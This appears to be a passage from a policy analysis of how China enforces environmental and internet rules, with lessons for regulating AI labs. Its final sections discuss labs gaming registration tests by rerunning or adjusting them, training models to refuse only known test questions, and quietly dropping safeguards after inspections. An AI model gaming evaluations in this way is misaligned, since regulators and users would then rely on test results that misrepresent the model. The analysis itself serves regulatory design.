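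These numbers don't measure how much cleaner the rivers became. If some production moved from the upstream factories to the downstream ones, part of the gap is pollution that moved with it. But the numbers are very strong evidence that officials enforced the rules where a sensor would record the result. Slides for an earlier version of the study, *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity* (2018), describe an internal city document from December 2017 that ordered a list of polluters to close until the readings at three monitoring stations met the national standard.

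### Who takes the reading

All of this depends on accurate pollution readings, and for years many readings were manipulated. Between about 2008 and 2012, cities reported their own counts of "Blue Sky Days", when air pollution stayed below a set level. A conference discussion of *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) cites work by Ghanem and Zhang, who found a suspiciously large number of days with reported pollution just below the cut-off.

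The central government then built about 1,500 automated stations in 367 cities. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared reported pollution just before and after monitoring became automatic, which happened on different dates in different cities. Across 654 comparisons, reported levels of PM10, the particles small enough to breathe in, jumped by 35% on average and stayed up. The air presumably didn't get much dirtier overnight. If it didn't change at all, the old reports had understated PM10 by about 26%.

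In a working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues found that underreporting was greater in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. One would expect this pattern if officials were hiding pollution, but not if the new instruments simply read higher than the old ones. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after monitoring was automated, so the false reports had probably led residents to protect themselves too little.

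Automation does not permanently prevent manipulation of pollution readings, because somebody has to run the stations. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines a later reform that assigned outside companies to monitor local air. Localities then made business deals with the companies assigned to them. After the deals, the stations reported less pollution, and officials took fewer enforcement actions against nearby polluters. This pattern strongly suggests that localities were buying leniency. A monitor that was independent when appointed could evidently become dependent later by gaining a valuable customer.

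Another approach is to have a higher authority monitor polluters too. Under a national programme, the central government supervised selected companies in addition to the usual local enforcement. Zhang, Chen and Guo (2018), in *Does central supervision enhance local environmental enforcement?*, compared companies on either side of the cut-off for inclusion and found that central supervision significantly reduced COD emissions. This is some of the better evidence for duplicate inspection, which probably worked here because the second inspector had different loyalties from the first. The result is little evidence of whether adding another agency that answers to the same local leader would help.

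### Campaigns and relapse

Central officials can also send inspectors for a short time. Van Rooij, in *The Campaign Enforcement Style* (2016), describes a Chinese pattern of long periods of weak enforcement followed by short, harsh campaigns. His earlier fieldwork covers the periods between campaigns.

In 1996 China's central government ordered local governments to shut small factories in the dirtiest industries. Within months they reported closing about 60,000. They had reason to exaggerate because they were reporting on their own work. About 30% of the closed factories later reopened, and a journalist found a small paper mill running again opposite a police station. A parallel campaign required large companies to meet discharge standards by the end of 2000. Soon after the deadline, about 15% of them stopped using their pollution-control equipment.

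The government responded with more campaigns. Between 2001 and 2004, inspections per campaign more than tripled, from 142,121 to about 470,000. Cases in which officials began to prepare a penalty rose by only about a quarter, from 18,084 to 23,000, so the share of inspections that led to a penalty case fell from 13% to 5%. Given how often violations recurred, van Rooij thinks the more likely explanation is that local officials met their targets in the easiest way, not that companies were obeying the law more. Officials could add inspections without hurting the local economy, while penalties might lead to job losses.

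A group of small chemical factories near Kunming shows how hard it was to make compliance last. Everyone knew they were discharging illegally, and national television had filmed it. But they did so at night, and inspectors from the city came by day because the mountain roads were bad. During the 2004 campaign, officials took nearly three months to collect enough evidence, then fined the factories and ordered them to stop. Nearly two months later, after the campaign had ended, van Rooij saw them working in daylight.

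Better data exist for the central inspections that began in December 2015. Over two years, teams visited every mainland province for about a month each. They included staff from the environment ministry and the party's personnel apparatus, so local leaders faced people who could affect their careers. The teams investigated more than 135,000 complaints. Authorities punished over 29,000 companies, detained 1,527 people and held almost 18,000 officials accountable. Fines totalled 1.4 billion yuan, or only about 48,000 yuan per punished company, so officials probably had more to fear than companies did.

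Karplus and Wu (2023), in *Dynamic responses of SO₂ pollution to China's environmental inspections*, studied how inspections affected coal power plants. Their 2020 working paper, *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, covers 973 plants in 89 cities and uses data from the air monitor nearest to each plant. It compares plants in cities under inspection with plants in cities not yet inspected, after weighting the two groups to make them similar. The comparison is fairly convincing because inspectors visited every province and didn't time their visits according to pollution levels.

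Sulphur dioxide concentrations near the plants fell by about 22% to 24% (25 to 27 log points) during the inspections, but returned to their earlier level within two to three months of the inspectors' departure. Plants can easily raise their emissions again because they remove the gas with devices called scrubbers, which they can switch off. By one estimate, running a scrubber costs a quarter of a generator's profit margin. Karplus and Wu add in a 2021 summary that inviting the public to complain about polluters did not make the improvement last.

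Pollution rebounded soonest at state-owned plants accountable to the central government, even though the central government had ordered the inspections. During the inspections, these plants cut pollution about as much as the others. Afterwards they had to deal only with a city bureau, which they outranked. Lieberthal had cited research suggesting that large state companies might be easier to regulate than township factories. Karplus and Wu's result suggests that this depends heavily on whether the regulator is senior enough.

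The relapse also shows the risk of relying on measurement alone. Accurate data made punishment possible, but central officials still had to decide to punish. They had automated readings from these cities throughout the period and could have seen the pollution return. Either they weren't looking closely or they had other priorities once the campaign was over.

A more optimistic study of the same inspections, *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* (Feng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), found that air quality in inspected provinces stayed better afterwards, mainly for PM10 and sulphur dioxide. It examined the air of whole cities instead of the air around power plants, so both results could be right if smaller polluters had closed for good. The longer-term improvement may also have come partly from other policies, since China was tightening its controls on coal throughout these years.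 The short-term fall in pollution is therefore much better established than any lasting one.

Repeating inspections may help prevent relapses. After the first full round, the government announced that it would repeat the inspections every few years. *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* argues that recurring waves signal a lasting priority and change what local officials expect. *Recentralization and the long-lasting effect of campaign-style enforcement*, which uses data from 2014 to 2016, finds that the effects of campaigns last longer where higher levels of government have more authority over enforcement. Both fit the relapses observed by van Rooij and by Karplus and Wu, because local officials could reasonably expect the pressure to pass.

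### Changing who is in charge

Most of these studies concern measurement, incentives and supervision from above. Fewer address whether it helps to have fewer agencies or a clearer leader, which is the question that matters most here. Three Chinese reforms are relevant to that question.

The river chief system makes one official, usually a senior local leader, responsible for each stretch of water. The city of Wuxi introduced it in 2007, after algae in Lake Tai fouled the city's tap water, and the central government later extended it to the whole country. The water, environment and agriculture departments keep their separate jobs, but the river chief has to answer for the result and has enough local authority to call them to a meeting.

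A river may improve after it gets a river chief because responsibility is clearer, because the chief's career now depends on the water quality, or because the local government has started to measure it more often. The cleanest test would compare rivers with and without a chief where officials already faced the same targets and monitoring. Like any other official, a river chief also has reason to concentrate on whatever the monitoring station records.

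Another reform took county environmental offices away from the local governments that Lieberthal had blamed and put them under city environmental bureaus, without changing the number of agencies. *Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources?* combines a national dataset with fieldwork in five provinces and finds that the change can reduce air pollution. The improvement came more from freeing the offices from local elites than from added staff or money, which administrative obstacles kept them from getting.

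Evidence on centralisation more generally is less encouraging. *Centralizing Trends and Pollution Law Enforcement in China*, which van Rooij co-wrote, finds that centralisation brought stricter and more frequent enforcement but only minor cuts in pollution. The introduction to a collection of studies, *Central–Local Relations*, concludes that stronger links between the ministry and local enforcers made it harder to invent data, but that recentralisation did not improve environmental governance in every case. Local staff still know more than their new superiors, and *Environmental Vertical Management Reform and Data Manipulation in the Public Sector* points out that officials with this advantage can pass upwards only the information that suits them.

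In 2018, China replaced its environment ministry with a larger Ministry of Ecology and Environment. The new ministry took over responsibility for climate policy from the NDRC, river discharge outlets from the water ministry, farm pollution from the agriculture ministry, and groundwater and marine pollution from other agencies. This reform is the nearest thing to a test of merging regulators, and formally it is the one most similar to creating a single AI regulator.

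The merger's effects are the hardest to isolate. It applied to the whole country at once, so there were no untouched provinces to compare with. It also came just after the first central inspections and while the government was still moving local offices under higher-level bureaus. The effects of changes made in 2008 are hard to separate for the same reason. Stoerk (2017) describes how the government turned a weak environment agency into a ministry, gave it high-level political backing and allowed it to track sulphur dioxide at the source. Any of these three changes could explain the better results after 2008.

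The next table sets out which of the possible causes each reform changed. Some entries are judgements, because officials rarely change only one thing.

| Reform | Fewer agencies | Clearer responsibility | Better measurement | Stronger incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion criteria of 2006 | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Upgrade to a ministry, 2008 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Automated air monitors | No | No | Yes | Indirectly |
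| Central inspections, 2015–2017 | No | No | Partly | Yes, for about a month |
| River chiefs | No | Yes | Varies | Usually |
| County offices under city bureaus | No | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Merger of 2018 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

The merger was the only reform that reduced the number of national agencies, and the evidence for it is the weakest. The clearest improvements came while authority over pollution remained divided, though a merged regulator might have done even better. Chinese regulators can therefore enforce a rule more strictly without first settling which ministry should be responsible for the subject.

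Researchers who study the newer reforms face the same difficulty. Tang, Liu and Tao (2025) used data from 192 cities to study the centralisation of environmental enforcement, which they describe as a response to fragmented enforcement, local protectionism and poor information. Even if a reform that addresses all three problems at once works very well, researchers may not be able to tell which of them mattered.

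### What carries over to AI

Local capture, the main problem in many of these studies, should be less serious for frontier labs because China has hundreds of thousands of factories but only a handful of leading AI developers. The CAC's second review in Beijing also makes it hard for a province to hide a lab, whereas a county could hide a factory from the national environment agency for years. Removing provincial cyberspace offices from local leaders' control would be the AI equivalent of moving county environmental offices under city bureaus, and it would ease the conflict of interest that local registration subsidies create.

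The problem of rank may be worse for AI. A city bureau struggled to control power plants that answered to Beijing. DeepSeek and Alibaba are private companies with no formal rank, but a provincial official would need some courage to delay a model that national leaders have praised. The central inspections suggest that such companies comply when senior officials pay attention, but that the attention has to last.

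Whether a lab would drop a safeguard after a campaign depends on what the safeguard costs to keep. A scrubber costs money every day it runs. Filters and monitoring staff also have running costs, and a lab could quietly reduce them after an inspection, much as a plant turns off its scrubber. Safety training stays in a model at no further cost, though it may weaken when the lab trains the next version. This would be a reason for AI inspectors to return unannounced and check running services. The CAC's campaigns against AI misuse have done this mainly for content and labels.

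Self-reporting is a closer match because labs write and run their own registration tests, much as cities counted their own Blue Sky Days. Officials also retest the models, which is an advantage over the old air reports. If the CAC released the labs' scores, even without names, researchers could look for the same pattern that revealed the cities' manipulation. Many models just above the 90% pass mark, with very few just below it, would suggest that labs were adjusting the test or rerunning it until they passed.

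The work on captured monitors is relevant to proposals for third-party verification of AI models. A testing company that also sells consulting or cloud services to labs would have a reason to test them leniently. Regulators could assign testers to labs, pay the testers from public funds and bar them from other business with the labs for several years. The case of the air monitors shows that the ban on other business is easy to overlook.

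The gap between factories upstream and downstream of a monitoring station also has a counterpart in AI regulation. A lab's public chatbot must go through CAC registration, much as an upstream factory's pollution passes the station, but no official examines a model that the lab keeps for its own engineers. If labs respond as factories did, they will put most of their effort into the models that officials examine. A second agency might change this if it examined internal models.

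Heavy metal pollution is perhaps the closest parallel. Local officials reduced the pollutants that affected their careers and left more dangerous ones alone. DeepSeek's R1-0528 fits this pattern because it is heavily censored but easy to misuse. But GLM-5.2's refusals of hacking requests suggest that labs sometimes have their own reasons to address a risk that registration doesn't measure.

The river studies also suggest adding the neglected harm to the list. For water, the main obstacle is money, because a laboratory can measure mercury about as reliably as COD, and a factory that removes mercury makes the water safer. An AI lab can more easily pass a test without solving the problem. It can train its model to refuse the questions on a known list, but the dangerous knowledge stays in the model and people can still get it by asking in a different way. Regulators who added weapons or hacking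 to the registration tests would therefore need to keep changing the questions.

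## Studies of internet regulation

China's AI rules grew out of its internet rules, and many of the same agencies and companies are involved. Internet regulation had much the same reputation as water policy. Miao, Jiang and Pang (2021), in *Historicizing Internet Regulation in China*, cite a commentator who compared internet regulation to "nine dragons bringing no rain". They count 71 national agencies that issued internet policies between 1994 and 2017.

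Leaked company records, lists of banned words taken from apps, and a public fight between two agencies show fairly well how companies behave when several authorities can punish them, although researchers can't measure censorship as precisely as air pollution.

### The fight over World of Warcraft

In 2009 the American online game World of Warcraft had about 11.5 million subscribers, nearly half of them in China. That summer NetEase took over the Chinese version from another local company, and the game was offline for about two months while it went through new approvals and edits. The trade publication Game Developer cites media claims that NetEase spent about 1 million yuan a day on servers for a closed test that began on 30 July. At that rate, NetEase would have spent around 50 million yuan by 19 September, when it opened registration to the public.

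The Ministry of Culture and the General Administration of Press and Publication (GAPP), which regulated publishing, both claimed the power to approve online games. In September a central office for public sector reform tried to divide the work between them. According to Chan (2009), in *Jurisdiction over Online Games in China*, the office made the ministry the sole regulator of online games but left GAPP to approve their "publication" before launch. The ministry then argued that "publication" covered only games on disks and other physical media, while GAPP argued that it covered any game a company offered to the public online.

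| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2009 | Public sector reform office | Divided authority between the ministry and GAPP |
| 19 September | NetEase | Opened the game to the public with only the ministry's approval |
| 28 September | GAPP | Declared that operating games without its approval was illegal |
| 2 November | GAPP | Ordered NetEase to stop charging players and registering new ones |
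| 3 November | Ministry of Culture | Said that GAPP had no power to punish game companies |
| Early 2010 | NetEase | Applied to GAPP for approval of the game's first expansion |
| February 2010 | GAPP | Approved the expansion |

The dates of the ruling and of GAPP's September notice come from the law firm Han Kun. Chan dates them ten and eleven days later, perhaps because officials published the documents some time after signing them.

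The ministry defended NetEase in public. Economic Observer's *World of Warcraft* (2009) reports that ministry officials called GAPP's order unwarranted, and that one described GAPP's new rules as "surly interference" in the industry. He added that the ministry had a duty to ensure the long-term development of Chinese gaming. Like MIIT in AI, the ministry both regulated and promoted its industry.

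NetEase obeyed neither of GAPP's demands, according to PC Invasion's *NetEase submits WoW to GAPP again*. GameSpot's *World of Warcraft expansion approved in China* implies that the company had stopped charging and registering players by February, so it may have complied in part later. As a small concession, it suspended new registrations for a week before the Lunar New Year while GAPP considered its application.

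Neither agency won outright. The ministry seems to have protected NetEase from the November order, but GAPP kept its power of approval, and NetEase had to seek that approval. InformationWeek's *WoW Expansion Closer To China Approval* reported that the game's second expansion needed permission from both agencies. In 2017 mobile games still needed approval from the ministry and a licence from GAPP's successor. The ruling meant to simplify matters had left one important word undefined, and companies had to apply to both agencies for at least eight years.

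### How the CAC became the lead regulator

By then the government had begun to concentrate authority over online content elsewhere. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces the CAC to an office that the State Council set up inside its information office in May 2011 to unify the work of the many agencies cleaning up the internet. The new office came out of the party's propaganda system, and its first director was also a deputy head of the propaganda department.

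In 2013 Xi Jinping acknowledged that internet regulation was fragmented. In February 2014 he chaired the first meeting of a party leading group on cybersecurity, and the 2011 office merged with that group's staff. That August the State Council gave the combined body authority over online content and enforcement, and it took the English name Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The 2016 Cybersecurity Law made the CAC the coordinator of cybersecurity work across the ministries. In 2018 the leading group became a permanent party commission, and the State Council confirmed that the CAC belonged under the party's Central Committee.

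The CAC quickly became a prolific rule-maker. Miao and colleagues collected 358 national internet policies and found that the CAC had issued or co-issued 47 in four years, or about 12 a year. MIIT had the highest total, 98, but over 24 years. This comparison slightly overstates the CAC's relative output, because every part of the government was writing more internet policies by then. The agencies issued 78 in 2016 alone.

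Joint issuance was common. Of the 358 policies, 102 (28%) were issued by at least two agencies and 256 by only one. The police issued 12 alone and 44 with others. Miao and colleagues don't give a yearly breakdown, so it is unclear from their results whether joint issuance became rarer as the CAC grew stronger. The practice has continued, however. Other agencies co-signed every departmental rule on AI that the CAC has led, and in February 2026 the CAC and ten ministries jointly released opinions on digital services for foreigners, Trivium China reported.

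The reforms therefore seem to have changed which agency leads more than how many agencies take part. Miao and colleagues expected this, because agencies such as MIIT were too influential for the CAC to monopolise the field. Their counts don't measure informal power. The propaganda department co-issued only seven of the policies, but it influences online content every day through instructions it doesn't publish as rules.

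Having dozens of regulators didn't prevent gaps. Li, Xu and colleagues (2018) analysed 1,931 Chinese internet policies and found that the policies concentrated on e-commerce and internet governance and somewhat neglected personal data. The national legislature didn't pass a law on personal information until 2021, more than two decades after the first internet rules. Many agencies could have proposed stronger protection, but heavy fines and a clear coordinator, the CAC, came only with the national law.

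### Lists that companies write for themselves

China's internet has a strong central regulator, but several audits have looked for signs of a central list of banned words and found none.

MacKinnon (2009), in *China's Censorship 2.0*, tested how 15 Chinese blog hosts treated politically sensitive posts. Their censorship varied even more than the researchers had expected, according to OpenNet Initiative's *How China censors blogs* (2009). Much of the sensitive material stayed online, and MacKinnon concluded that a blogger could improve a post's chances with knowledge and strategy. The method's weakness is that researchers have to guess what a company might censor before they can test it.

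In *Every Rose Has Its Thorn*, Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues reverse-engineered the software of four video platforms, YY, 9158, Sina Show and GuaGua, where users mostly watched one another sing karaoke. Each platform had built its filter into the program on the user's computer, so the researchers could extract the complete lists of keywords that triggered it instead of guessing them. They collected 42 lists containing 17,547 different keywords.

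To compare two lists, the researchers divided the number of keywords on both lists by the number on at least one of them. Two lists of 100 keywords with 20 in common would score 20 ÷ 180, or about 0.11, while identical lists would score 1. Lists from different companies had very little in common. The exception was GuaGua, which had copied a 2004 list almost exactly from an older chat program. GuaGua's founders had worked for the company behind that program, so they probably brought the list with them.

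The companies largely agreed on which subjects to block but differed in how extensively they blocked them. All four platforms blocked sexual material, references to the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, and the names of certain party officials. YY's main list had more than 13,000 entries, including many references to the 1989 Tiananmen killings, whereas GuaGua's had 58 and mentioned no political events. List length is only a rough guide to strictness, because thousands of the collected keywords were web addresses, many for scams, and GuaGua said it had more than 100 people checking content by hand. Three of the platforms also blocked references to their competitors, which regulators probably did not request.

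Four platforms are too few to explain why lists differ, so the researchers turned to mobile games. Game companies must submit their keyword lists to regulators, which would give officials an easy opportunity to impose a standard list. *Measuring Decentralization of Chinese Keyword Censorship via Mobile Games* (Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata, 2017) analyzed a first sample of 132 lists from 113 games and a second of 167 lists from 129 games by popular publishers and developers.

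They then checked whether games that shared a characteristic also had similar keyword lists. For example, if city authorities dictated the keywords, games from the same city should have had similar lists. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| What the games had in common | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's city | −0.01 | Not reported |
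| Developer's city | −0.01 | Not reported |
| Genre | −0.01 | Not reported |
| Similar approval date | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| Publisher | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Developer | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Sharing a publisher or a developer was the only factor that predicted similar lists in both samples. The correlations are weak, so even games from one company often had quite different lists. This is strong evidence against a single official list or separate lists for each city. It is weaker evidence about what officials did with the lists they received, since they may have rejected some that were too short. Most of these games reached the market through the culture ministry and the press regulator, so the result doesn't show how the CAC would have handled them.

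### Orders at Weibo

The Committee to Protect Journalists' *The business of censorship* (2016) describes internal censorship logs from April 2011 to late 2014 that a former employee of Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, leaked to the organization. Various agencies sent specific orders through messaging apps to a government relations specialist at Weibo's parent company, Sina, who passed them to the managers of about 150 censors. The former employee said that the CAC had the highest authority but that even the agriculture ministry could order Weibo to remove posts.

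Some orders named the posts and accounts that officials wanted gone. Others were much vaguer and conveyed the general "spirit" of a government meeting that the specialist had attended. The managers then decided how to carry out the orders. They could delete a post, stop users from sharing it, or hide it from everyone except its author without the author knowing.

In January 2013 journalists at the newspaper Southern Weekly protested after officials rewrote their new year editorial, and many people supported them on Weibo. Managers at Sina, which ran Weibo, told its censors to remove attacks on the provincial propaganda chief but to leave ordinary criticism alone. The next day they told the censors not to be stricter than Tencent, which ran a competing service. Three days after that, their instructions included "Do not overkill". Sina evidently worried that users would leave if it censored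 more than Tencent did.

In *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, Miller (2018) measured this reluctance using leaked Weibo documents and large databases of posts. Miller found that Weibo disobeyed 16% of government directives, mainly because it didn't want to be stricter than Tencent. The division of authority among agencies made the problem worse. Miller's documents may come from the same leak as the CPJ's, so the two accounts probably aren't independent. The documents also cover only one company, in a period that ended just as the CAC was gaining its full powers.

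Weibo was stricter about the most sensitive subjects. After an attack on a police station in Xinjiang in July 2011, managers ordered censors to act "resolutely" against posts criticising the police or ethnic policy, and warned them that the police were watching. The company had good reason to be afraid, because an earlier microblogging site, Fanfou, had been offline for 16 months after users posted about riots in the same region.

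### Choosing a level of caution

Chinese regulators hold platforms responsible for what users post, but the published list of forbidden subjects includes broad categories such as "disrupting social order and stability". A platform can't look up whether a particular joke about a minister falls into that category, so it has to estimate how likely the joke is to cause trouble and how serious the trouble would be.

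Suppose that leaving a post up earns a platform 1 yuan, and the penalty for leaving up a forbidden post is 1,000 yuan. The platform should delete anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being punished, even though nearly all of those posts would never have caused a problem. This is over-compliance, and a company doesn't have to be especially cautious to do it.

Adding regulators can make a platform delete more posts. If one agency has a 0.05% chance of punishing the platform for a post, the expected penalty is 0.5 yuan and the platform leaves the post up. If three agencies each have that chance independently, the expected penalty rises to about 1.5 yuan and the platform deletes it. But if deleting the post would also drive its author to a rival, making the post worth 2 yuan to the platform, the platform would keep it. The expected penalty would fall if one agency were willing to protect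 the platform from the others, as the culture ministry protected NetEase.

Penalties have been large enough to make caution sensible. During a campaign against online pornography in 2014, regulators fined Sina 5.1 million yuan and temporarily revoked some of its licences. Some companies are more cautious than others because they differ in how much they would lose from such penalties and how many users they would lose by being strict. Human Rights Watch's *Race to the Bottom* (2006) found that some companies were already censoring what they thought the government wanted removed, without waiting for an order.

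### The Didi review

The ride-hailing company Didi raised $4.4 billion by selling shares in New York at the end of June 2021. It had met the requirements for an American listing, and Chinese law at the time didn't require it to get approval at home. Two days later, on 2 July, the CAC opened its first cybersecurity review, of Didi. The agency stopped the company from registering new users and soon ordered app stores to remove its apps.

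According to DigiChina, the CAC may have asked Didi to postpone the listing, and Didi may have angered it by going ahead. Unlike in the World of Warcraft dispute, no Chinese ministry is known to have approved the listing or defended it afterwards. Didi had satisfied the regulators whose permission it needed, but the CAC objected even though its permission apparently wasn't required.

The CAC changed the rules only after it had acted against Didi. On 10 July it published a draft requiring certain companies with personal data on more than a million people to undergo a review before listing abroad. The review of Didi lasted more than a year, although the normal limit was a few months, and by the time it ended Didi had lost half its market value. The company was fined $1.2 billion for breaking the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, well over a thousand times what Sina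 was fined in 2014.

Other companies learned less from the Didi case than the size of the fine would suggest. The CAC listed many violations but withheld the full decision on national security grounds, and it never explained what had prompted the review. Soon after opening the Didi review, it opened reviews of two more companies but announced no decision on either. Those companies said only that they had fixed the problems, without describing them.

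A sensible executive would probably have decided to ask the CAC before doing anything important, even when no rule required it. The executive also couldn't count on the courts. DigiChina found no lawsuits against the national CAC. In 2019 a Harbin court held that the city's cyberspace office was not a body that people could sue, although Shanghai's office accepted the role of defendant in a case the following year.

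A published rule with a clear threshold would have protected data with less disruption. Companies with fewer than a million users could have ignored it, and larger ones would have known when to apply. The draft rule moved in this direction, but companies learned from the order of events to watch the CAC's attitude as well as its rules.

### Caution or room to bargain

Divided authority could make companies over-comply because any of several agencies might punish them. It could also let them delay, bargain, or find a friendly ministry. The studies contain good examples of both effects, partly because they measure different things.

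Miller could compare Weibo's behaviour with government directives, so there is fairly direct evidence that Weibo disobeyed some of them. The keyword studies had no directives to compare with, so they can't show whether a game company that blocks thousands of words is going beyond what officials want or doing exactly what they would have demanded. Over-compliance is therefore harder to prove than disobedience, even if it is more common.

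The importance of the subject explains the pattern better than the number of agencies does. Weibo calibrated its response to the Southern Weekly protest, but it told its staff to take no chances over Xinjiang. It dealt with the same agencies in both cases, but the leadership cared more about Xinjiang and the punishment could be more severe.

Bargaining also seems to require an ally or a rival. NetEase could resist GAPP because another agency publicly insisted that the order was invalid. Weibo could justify less strict enforcement by pointing to its rival Tencent. Didi had neither, and it faced the CAC, which had much more political backing than GAPP had in 2009. The CAC's rise may not be the only reason for the difference, because Chinese politics changed in many other ways between 2009 and 2021, and Didi's case came in the middle of the technology crackdown that Zhang's theory describes.

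Regulation remained vague after authority was concentrated. The 2017 game lists still varied by company, and after Didi was fined, companies had to guess what had triggered the review. A single powerful regulator that keeps its reasons secret can create as much uncertainty as several weak ones, and companies have nobody else to appeal to.

### The same pressures on AI labs

For prohibited content, a chatbot provider is in much the same position as a video platform or game company. The CAC's registration standard is more precise than the old list of forbidden subjects, but each lab still writes its own keywords and test questions. China's leadership also pays attention to content, and violations are easy to see. Labs will therefore probably be cautious but differ in which questions they refuse, as the two Chinese models with the highest refusal rates in Pan and Xu's tests may have done.

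Severe risks have had less political priority, and outsiders can rarely see a violation. In the example of the 1-yuan post, the chance of punishment would be close to zero, and no realistic fine would change the company's decision. Making labs vaguely liable for "serious harm" would probably achieve little until a public accident, after which labs might well restrict far more than necessary.

Weibo's concern about Tencent could apply to AI labs too. A lab that withholds a model's weights for three months of safety testing gives its competitors three months to attract its users. If labs are as reluctant as Weibo to be stricter than their rivals, voluntary delays like Z.ai's will stay short. A duty that applied to every leading lab at once would remove most of that disadvantage, whichever agency enforced it.

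DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly have clearance from the commerce ministry's side for open-source releases, but the 2021 Didi case suggests that the CAC could still object to a particular model later. A lab aware of that case would probably consult the CAC informally before a release. This could give the CAC some influence over the release of weights, which its registration system doesn't cover, though outsiders couldn't know what it had asked for.

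Regulators can be more specific when they want to be. On 3 February 2026, the CAC called in many internet platforms and told them to proceed with a trial "negative list" of algorithms for consumer services. A similar list for frontier models could name the abilities that a lab must test for and the results that would prevent a release. Labs would have to guess less, and officials could check whether they had done the tests.
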